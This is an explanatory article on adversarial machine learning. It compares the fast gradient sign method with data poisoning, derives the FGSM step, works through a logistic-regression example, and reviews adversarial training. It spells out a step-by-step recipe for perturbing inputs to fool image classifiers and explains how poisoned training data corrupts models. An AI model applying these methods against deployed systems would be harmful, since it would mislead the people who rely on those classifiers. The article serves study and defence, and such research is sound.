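# Fast gradient sign attacks and data poisoning compared

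## Training, inference and what an attacker can change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and data poisoning both make a machine-learning model give wrong answers. FGSM makes a small, calculated change to an input, such as a photograph, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Data poisoning changes the examples a model learns from, so that training produces a faulty model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM as a way to attack neural networks with little computation. Both methods belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and they share more mathematics than one might expect of attacks made at different stages.

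### One loss, two gradients

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Its input x is a photograph, represented as a list of pixel values, and the label y is the correct class. The loss J(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on that photograph. It is near zero when the classifier gives the correct class almost all the probability, and large when it gives most of the probability to the wrong class.

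A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that somebody could adjust. Each slope is the rate at which J rises when that number goes up a little and the others stay put. Since J depends on both θ and x, it has a gradient with respect to each. Training follows the first, downhill: the training algorithm computes the slopes over a batch of labelled examples, moves every parameter a small step against its slope, and repeats until the average loss is low. An attacker on inputs follows the second, uphill. The parameters now stay fixed and the pixels move. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write the two problems in nearly the same form:

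- training: minimise J(θ, x, y) over θ
- attack: maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, where δ is a change to the input from some permitted set

In lecture slides at Purdue, Chan (2020) describes training as a search for good parameters and the attack as a search for "a nasty x".

Logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is, makes the symmetry visible. It has one weight per pixel and computes a score s = w·x + b, positive for one class and negative for the other. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss is J = log(1 + exp(−ys)). Write p for the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. Differentiating J then gives

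- with respect to the weights: −y p x
- with respect to the input: −y p w

The two lines differ only in the last factor. A training step moves the weights along the input, and an attack step moves the input along the weights, with the opposite sign. To alter an input usefully, an attacker therefore needs to know something about the weights. The first line also means that training adds multiples of its examples to the weights. Poisoning relies on this, because anyone who can choose some of the examples can influence the model.

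Poisoning attacks are harder to compute than FGSM attacks because the poisons (the examples that the attacker inserts or alters) cause harm only through their effect on training. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) treat FGSM-style attacks and poisoning within one optimisation framework. They note that poisoning is harder to derive because it is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another.

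### The training stage and the deployment stage

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. It divides a model's life into two stages. In the training stage, the model learns the parameters that minimise its error on the training data. In the deployment stage, it makes predictions on new, unlabelled inputs, a process called inference.

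A poisoning attack, as the term is used here, is any attack in the training stage, whether the attacker controls training examples, labels, parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Data poisoning is the narrower case in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. An inference-time attack, or evasion, leaves the trained model alone and changes only its inputs. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one way to produce it.

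*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor to the 2025 edition dated 9 November 2026, still sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and is open for comment until 18 December.

The division by stage goes back to work on spam filters and intrusion detectors, the programs that watch a network for break-ins. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguished causative attacks, which alter training by influencing the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not affect it. The paper's exploratory attacker mostly gathers information by probing the learner or analysing it offline, a description that does not quite fit FGSM. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reworded the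 definition to cover attacks that "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training", which fits FGSM exactly. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, still uses the terms "causative" and "exploratory" to sort attacks by phase.

The 2010 paper illustrates both kinds with a spammer trying to get a message into people's inboxes. The exploratory spammer replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms until the filter lets the message through. The causative spammer, planning to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", first sends harmless mail built from the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only individual words, not their order, cannot distinguish the two messages, so after retraining on the harmless one, it lets the real one through.

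Barreno and colleagues also describe each kind of attack as a game with a fixed order of moves. In both games, the defender first picks a learning algorithm. In the exploratory game, the training data then come from a source the attacker can't influence, training produces a classifier, and the attacker supplies test inputs that may depend on that classifier. The causative game also lets the attacker choose where the training data come from, so the attacker may use both the training data and the later inputs. Many poisoning attacks use only the training data, but a backdoor attack needs both because a trigger in the input activates the backdoor.

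### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Without one, a claim that an attack or defence works means very little.

Attackers' goals fall mainly under integrity and availability, and the definitions of both have broadened. For Barreno and colleagues in 2006, an integrity attack got hostile traffic classified as normal, and an availability attack caused so many errors of every kind that the system became unusable. For Vassilev and colleagues, an integrity violation is any deliberate interference that makes the model's predictions serve the attacker's ends, and an availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. (They also list privacy attacks, which extract information and need not cause any wrong answers.) Under the broader definitions, FGSM is still an integrity attack even if it succeeds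 on every image in a test set, because the attacker has to alter each image and other people's images are classified as before. An availability attack by poisoning, in contrast, causes errors on inputs that nobody has altered.

"Targeted" also has two meanings. In the 2006 scheme, a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of them, and its opposite is an indiscriminate attack. In work on adversarial examples, an attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class that the model should output, and untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong class. Targeted poisoning is targeted in the first sense because it changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs.

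An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole system: the training data, architecture, training settings and, after training, the parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a worst-case test. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Demontis and colleagues use a stricter definition in which the attacker cannot query the target at all, so two results labelled "black-box" may rest on quite different assumptions.

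Without queries to the target, the attacker needs a surrogate model. The attacker collects data resembling the victim's, trains the surrogate on it, computes the attack with full access to the surrogate, and then uses the result on the target. The attack transfers if it still succeeds there. The procedure is the same for adversarial examples and poisons. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, Demontis and colleagues found that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is and how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's. Simpler surrogates usually did better, because their loss varies less from one training set to another and has fewer poor local optima where the attacker can get stuck. All the poisoning attacks in these tests were availability attacks, so the findings are weaker evidence about poisoning aimed at a single input.

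White-box knowledge also means something different for a poisoner. A white-box FGSM attacker can read θ, but a poisoner acts before the victim's θ exists. At most, the poisoner knows the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and can use them to train a copy and estimate θ. The copy can be practically exact for logistic regression. A neural network's final parameters depend on random starting values and the order of the examples, so the copy is approximate, and even a very well-informed poisoner is working with something like a surrogate.

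### How much the attacker may change

Inference-time attacks on images usually limit the max norm of the change δ, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single colour value. The perturbation budget ε is the ceiling on this norm. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum for a valid image. Researchers often rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write a budget of 8 as 8/255, or about 0.031.

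The max norm does not limit how many values change. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and the attacker may shift every one by the full ε. By contrast, a limit on the sum of all the changes favours large changes to a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues motivate the max norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not give different answers for images whose pixels differ by less than that. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they use a much larger ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 grey levels. They argue that this is fair because each pixel there means little more than ink or no ink. Their best-known example, on a photograph, uses an ε of 0.007. That would be nearly two levels on the 0-to-1 scale, but it is one level here because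 the network converts pixels to a different scale, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

Poisoning has a second budget, the poison fraction, which is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues point out that a learner can hardly learn anything useful if the attacker has arbitrary control over the whole training set, so the interesting cases involve control over only part of it. They cite a 1993 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li for a standard theoretical model of learning. If the learner aims for an error rate of at most r, an attacker with free control over a fraction r/(1 + r) of the examples can in general prevent it from reaching that target. For a target of 10 per cent error, that fraction is about 9 per cent of the data, and for 1 per cent error it is just under 1 per cent. The result covers worst-case attackers, and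 not every learning system fits the model, but it shows that a learner aiming for a lower error rate can tolerate less bad data.

Attackers also differ in their control over labels. Some can both submit training examples and label them. Others can only submit examples that somebody else labels, as when antivirus software labels files that anyone may upload. Poisons made under that restriction are clean-label, meaning their labels still look right to a human. A poisoner may face limits on the number of examples, their labels and the size of the change to each, or on only one of these, so an example with an obviously altered image and a false label is still a poison.

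### Two meanings of "when"

An FGSM attack causes harm as soon as the attacker submits an altered input and the model misclassifies it. The attack leaves the model unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts during training, but the harm occurs only once the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about availability attacks, which can begin during training or deployment but typically take effect at deployment.

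The delay between poisoning the data and exploiting the model is a disadvantage for the attacker. A spammer who sends harmless mail in advance can't be sure the filter will retrain on it before the real campaign begins. The delay also gives the defender time to inspect the data and test the model before anyone relies on it. Testing is more likely to reveal a poison that degrades the whole model, because the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A poison that affects a single input may barely change them.

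Some systems continue training while they are deployed. A spam filter that learns from incoming mail can classify a message today and train on it tomorrow. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that this kind of continuous learning may make causative attacks simpler, and that gradual ones may be difficult to detect. The kind of attack on such a system depends on whether the attacker's data changes θ, not on when the attack happens.

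Six questions are enough to place an attack of either kind:

- What does the attacker want: one wrong answer, many, or a model that nobody can use?
- When does the attacker act, and when does the harm appear?
- What can the attacker change, how much of it, and by how much?
- What does the attacker know about the model, its data and its training?
- How far does the damage reach beyond the inputs or examples that the attacker altered?
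- Which defence works, and what does it cost?

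## How the fast gradient sign method fools a finished model

### The slow search that came first

Researchers could fool neural networks a year before FGSM existed, but only slowly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and looked for the smallest change that would make a network output a wrong label of their choice. For an image x with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a wrong label l, the problem was to

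- minimise ‖r‖₂, the Euclidean length of the change r
- while making the network label x + r as l and keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

The labelling condition is hard to optimise directly because a label jumps from one class to the next, leaving no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised c‖r‖ + J(θ, x + r, l) instead. J is the loss against the wrong label l, so a low value means that the network classifies the changed image as l. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They used a version of L-BFGS that keeps the pixels in range. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as also searching for the value of c that gives the closest adversarial example. Each run of L-BFGS takes many gradients, and the search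 requires a new run for every value of c it tries.

The method worked on every image tested. It made AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, classify randomly chosen pictures as "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see. On MNIST digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

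The changes also carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST and attacked the first. The second network misclassified 5.9 per cent of the resulting images, but when the researchers enlarged the same changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent. Random noise of the same strength produced an error rate under 3 per cent.

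Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that are close to nearly every image, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. Two of the same researchers, Goodfellow and Szegedy, soon argued more simply that networks behave too much like linear functions, and they derived FGSM from that idea.

### Why the answer is a sign

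FGSM gives up on finding the smallest change. The attacker fixes the budget ε in advance and asks which change within it raises the loss on the correct label the most. Call that change η. If η is small, the new loss is roughly the old loss plus, for each pixel, the slope times the distance moved:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·η, where g = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The old loss is fixed, so the attacker has to maximise the dot product g·η = g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ, with no ηᵢ larger than ε in either direction. A max-norm limit applies to each pixel separately, so the problem splits into n tiny ones. Where the slope gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Together these choices give

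η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

The sizes of the slopes no longer appear in η. A pixel with almost no slope moves as far as the steepest one, because the max norm limits each pixel separately. Under a limit on Euclidean length, moving one pixel leaves less room to move the others, so the best change is proportional to the gradient itself, εg/‖g‖₂. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues named this variant the fast gradient L₂ method. The two methods are easy to confuse. For example, the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, omits the sign function from its formula for FGSM.

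For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with a target label t and steps downhill, which makes t more probable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step of gradient descent on the loss for t, which means that

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the targeted version of the method to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, but Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried something similar. They started with images of random noise, the same size as those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class. This succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time on average across the classes. It worked every time for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7 per cent of the time for airplanes.

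The whole untargeted attack takes six steps:

1. Run x through the network and compute the loss J(θ, x, y) for the correct label y.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the slope of the loss at every pixel, leaving θ alone.
3. Replace each slope with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
5. Clip the result: reset any value above the valid maximum to the maximum, and any value below the minimum to the minimum.
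6. Run the clipped image through the network and see whether the answer has changed.

Step 2 uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes for the weights during training, and continues it one stage further back to the pixels. Any software that can train the network can therefore attack it with one forward and one backward pass.

The attack may fail at step 6. If it does, the attacker can raise ε or switch to projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed range after each. If the attack succeeds, the attacker can try a smaller ε. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that this may still not find the smallest possible change, because it searches in only one direction.

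### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression model has three input features, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias. For the input x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the score w·x, also called the logit, is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The model converts this into a probability for the positive class of 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 0.65. The positive class is correct, and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 0.2.

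The slope of the loss at each feature is −p times the weight, where p = 0.35 is the probability of the wrong class.

| Feature | Weight | Slope of the loss | Old value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.35 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The new logit is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.1. The probability of the positive class falls to 0.475, so the prediction changes to negative. The logit fell by 0.7, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.2 × 3.5), so any ε above 0.6/3.5, or about 0.17, would have changed the prediction.

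The linear approximation is slightly off even here. It predicts that the loss will rise from 0.44 to 0.69, but the loss rises to 0.74. The error doesn't affect the attack, because the loss in logistic regression depends on the input only through the logit, and the sign step lowers the logit as far as the budget allows. FGSM therefore finds the worst input in the permitted range for this model, while for a deep network its result is a good guess at the worst input.

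A change of 0.2 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but an attacker with only three features to alter has to make large changes. An image has many more features. Suppose a logistic regression model for MNIST, whose images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, has weights that are all either 0.02 or −0.02. With ε = 0.25, each pixel can shift the logit by only 0.005, but FGSM makes all 784 shifts in the same direction, which moves the logit by 3.92. That is enough to reduce a model's confidence in the right class from 88 per cent to 13 per cent.

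If the same 0.25 is added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, most of the resulting shifts cancel, and the typical total shift (one standard deviation) is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Each pixel changes as much as before, but the effect is 28 times smaller. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it would be about 388 for a colour image with 150,528 values.

A linear model responds to whatever part of a picture lines up with its weights, even when the rest of the picture is far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary pictures.

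### The results of 2014

The most famous demonstration in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, a change invisible to the eye, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. One photograph can't show how often the attack works, so error rates on whole test sets are better evidence.

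| Data | Model | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

A softmax classifier extends logistic regression to more than two classes. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on unaltered 3s and 7s.

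The values of ε here are much larger than the one used for the panda. At ε = 0.25, an MNIST digit is visibly altered, although people can still read it easily. On CIFAR-10, preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The maxout network made fewer mistakes than the softmax classifier but made them with higher confidence, so a user could not have spotted the attack by looking for low-confidence answers.

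Later tests on ImageNet gave lower error rates. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks*, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM made the network's first choice wrong about 63 to 69 per cent of the time for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. Raising the budget sixteenfold made very little difference. In a linear model the damage would keep growing with ε, so these networks can't have been close to linear over the distances that the larger budgets allow.

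### Why the same change fools other models

The linear view offers an explanation for transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had observed but could not explain. On this view, the direction of the change is what matters, so an attack made for one network only has to point roughly the right way to work on another. Any η that has a positive dot product with the second model's gradient will raise its loss, provided ε is large enough. If adversarial examples instead lay in scattered pockets, an attack on one network should miss the pockets of another. The 2013 results fit the linear view well, because lengthening the changes without altering their direction raised the error on the other network from 5.9 to 43 per cent.

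Goodfellow and colleagues checked the idea by following a single FGSM direction for one image of a 4 and recording the maxout network's scores for all ten digits at each distance. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes ε. If the wrong answers had been confined to a small pocket, a slightly longer or shorter step would have restored the right one.

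Different models also tend to assign an adversarial example to the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they computed FGSM examples on a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network scores an input by its distance from a learned centre and is much less linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they assigned the same class 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the RBF and maxout networks.

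If wrong answers fell evenly on the nine other digits, two unrelated models would agree about 11 per cent of the time. Even the RBF network agreed far more often than that. It also chose the softmax classifier's class 53.6 per cent of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that it too has a strong linear component. But models may also agree because some digits look alike, and any decent classifier might mistake a smudged 4 for a 9. The gap between 84.6 and 54.3 per cent is therefore the better evidence for their hypothesis, though it comes from one data set and three models. They acknowledged that the hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer.

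The RBF network was also a test of whether less linear models resist attack. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, its error rate was 55.4 per cent, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, against 60.6 per cent on clean images. An RBF unit is confident only near its centre, so its confidence falls when an attack moves the input away. The same property makes it poor at recognising new examples. Attempts to build deeper models with this behaviour failed because every version that resisted the attack also did badly on its own training data.

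Averaging over several networks helped very little. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging should cancel those quirks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their outputs. The group misclassified 91.1 per cent of FGSM examples computed against all its members, and 87.9 per cent of those computed against just one. A generative model, trained to capture what digits look like as well as to label them, did no better, with an error rate of 97.5 per cent.

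### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the dimension argument is mistaken because the logit grows with the number of pixels as fast as the attacker's effect on it. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size, and measured the Euclidean length of the change needed to fool the classifier on 99 per cent of the test digits. The length was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the attack easier.

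They are right about the ratio, but the comparison with random noise still holds, because the effect of noise grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. High dimension therefore explains why a calculated change has more effect than a random one of the same size, but not why a change too small to see is enough to fool the model.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. An attacker who follows its gradient has to turn the black half grey and then white, and by that point a person would agree that the class has changed. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial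 examples.

The change that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s also looks different from the one that fools GoogLeNet. The first is plainly visible and looked to Tanay and Griffin like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the second looks like faint static. Tanay and Griffin doubted that one explanation could cover both.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains adversarial examples by the angle of the boundary between classes. Images of digits occupy only a thin slice of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly well within the slice but tilt so that it passes very close to the data just outside it. A follow-up, *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), demonstrates the effect on 3s and 7s, using a direction u along which natural digits hardly vary. Adding larger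 multiples of u to the classifier's weights left its accuracy unchanged but made it easier to fool with small changes along u.

Tanay and Griffin concluded that strong adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, and that regularisation, which penalises large weights, should reduce them. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 results on softmax classifiers are consistent with this. The average change per pixel needed to bring accuracy down to zero rose from 0.062 with the weakest penalty to 0.14 with the strongest, but the test error on clean digits also rose, from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

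PGD usually succeeds more often than FGSM. It would not if the loss were linear throughout the permitted range, because a single FGSM step would then reach the worst point. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take this as a sign that local non-linearity is critical. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The second point conflicts with Goodfellow and colleagues' hopes for non-linear models, though less with their RBF result, where the gain was in confidence and hardly in accuracy.

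### Explanations in 2025 and 2026

There is still no accepted explanation for why the attack works. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) lists local linearity as one of several candidates, along with the geometry of class boundaries and the size of the weights.

One recent candidate explanation for this vulnerability is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. As superposition increased, the networks generally became easier to attack, and training them to resist attack reduced superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,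 Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that superposition was enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings, and they propose it as a reason attacks transfer between models.

The superposition explanation resembles the linear one. In both, the attacker adds up many small contributions into a large dot product, but here they come from features inside the network instead of pixels. The evidence from full-size networks is weaker, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in ResNet18, an image classifier, using a second network trained to separate the features. In the last group of layers, clean images activated about 126 features on average, FGSM examples 128 and PGD examples 351. If attacks work by activating overlapping features, the increase under PGD supports that explanation, but the small change under FGSM gives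 little evidence about whether FGSM works that way.

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about 10. A set that extends in nearly every dimension is bound to pass close to any given image, so a small change to the image is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those more robust to attack had sets of lower dimension, but even the most robust network's set had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and the argument that high dimension causes the weakness rests on a simplified geometric model.

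In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested how image size affects a network's vulnerability. They shrank three collections of detailed images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained deep networks separately at each size. They then attacked the networks with a version of PGD and recorded the mean squared change per pixel that gave a 90 per cent success rate. As the images grew, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold for photographs of food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. Forcing a network to choose a particular wrong class required only slightly more change than forcing it to choose any wrong class, and the difference shrank in larger images.

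Tanay and Griffin found the opposite, but they had enlarged small images of digits, which adds pixels without adding detail, and had tested only linear classifiers. The newer result is the better guide for deep networks and real images. It suggests that Goodfellow and colleagues were right that dimension matters, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

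Adversarial examples may have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that manipulate real but fragile patterns in the data from those that don't, and proposes a way to tell them apart. Linearity probably contributes to many adversarial examples, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PGD regularly finds ones that a straight step misses.

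### What the attacker needs

FGSM works whichever explanation is right, as long as the signs of the slopes at x are still a fair guide at a distance ε away. The attacker wants a trained model to misclassify a particular input, either as any wrong class or as a chosen one. The attacker must control the values that reach the model and may change each by at most ε. In the white-box case, the attacker also needs the gradient with respect to the input, which in practice requires knowing the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker does not need the training data.

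An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can use a surrogate model instead, but usually needs a larger perturbation budget. Even then, the attack may fail more than half the time, as happened in the 2013 experiment.

The gradient depends on the image, so attacking a deep network requires a new calculation for each one. With logistic regression, however, the gradient's signs are the same for every image with the same label, so the attacker can compute one pattern and use it for every 3 in the test set. The attacker still has to add the pattern to each image, and images without it are unaffected.

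The attack does not change the model's parameters, so GoogLeNet still classifies the original photograph as "panda" afterwards, with 57.7 per cent confidence.

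## Fast gradient sign examples used by the defender during training

The person training a model can also use FGSM. In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs training examples, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them so that it learns to classify such inputs correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but L-BFGS was too slow to produce adversarial examples in large numbers. FGSM was fast enough to make adversarial training practical.

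### A defence that alters the training data

Adversarial training changes both the training data and θ, so it closely resembles data poisoning. The main difference is that the trainer makes the changes to improve the model. The labels also stay correct, since a perturbed 3 is still a 3. And the trainer recomputes the perturbations as the model changes, so each one is an attack on the current model.

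Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, which weights the two losses equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. In each training step, the trainer first computes the slopes at the pixels and builds the perturbed images, then updates the parameters using both the original and perturbed images. The extra forward and backward pass roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

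The parameter update treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on θ. The sign function's derivative is zero except where the function jumps, so the gradient doesn't capture how the perturbation would change with θ. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried smoother perturbations whose derivatives do capture this, such as small rotations of the input, but these improved accuracy on clean images much less.

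### The worst-case loss in logistic regression

For logistic regression, the loss on FGSM examples has an exact formula. Write ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), so that the ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)). The gradient with respect to the input is −ypw, and p is positive, so the FGSM change is η = −εy · sign(w). Substituting x + η for x gives

y(w·(x + η) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

because y² = 1 and w·sign(w) is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

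ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

For the earlier example with three features, this is ζ(0.7 − 0.6), or 0.74, as before.

The 2014 paper gives the loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only when y = 1. When y = −1, the ε‖w‖₁ term is negative when it should be positive, so larger weights would appear to protect the model from attack.

The correct formula also shows how the defence works. A training step on the perturbed example adds a multiple of yp(x + η) to the weights, where p is now the probability of the wrong class after the attack. Multiplying this out gives

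ypx − pε · sign(w)

The first term is the example's usual contribution to the update. The second pushes every weight towards zero by the same amount, whatever the label. When a weight crosses zero, the push reverses direction. If the trainer had computed the perturbations once and kept them, they would continue to push the weight in the old direction, now away from zero. Recomputing the perturbations is therefore part of what makes them a defence.

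The second term resembles L¹ weight decay, a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay pushes the weights with the same force throughout training, while the adversarial push contains the factor p and fades once the model gives confident, correct answers even under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training of a maxout network on MNIST worked well with ε = 0.25, but L¹ decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5 per cent error on the training set.

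### Results on MNIST

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The error rose to 1.14 per cent without adversarial training, but averaged 0.782 per cent over five runs with it.

The effect on FGSM examples was far larger.

| Training of the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
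|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| With random noise of +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| With random noise drawn evenly between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| With FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The 17.9 per cent figure may be for the larger network, which the paper introduces first. The two noise controls show that a disturbance of the same size is not enough on its own. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the network is rarely trained on a difficult example.

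The table reports the adversarially trained network's error only on the attack used in its training. FGSM examples computed on the original network and transferred to that network caused 19.6 per cent error, slightly more than the 17.9 per cent from examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This is surprising because an attacker with full access to a model should do better than one working from a copy of a different model. The difference is small, but later work found much larger ones.

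### A stronger attack inside the training loop

In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and four colleagues presented adversarial training as a min-max problem:

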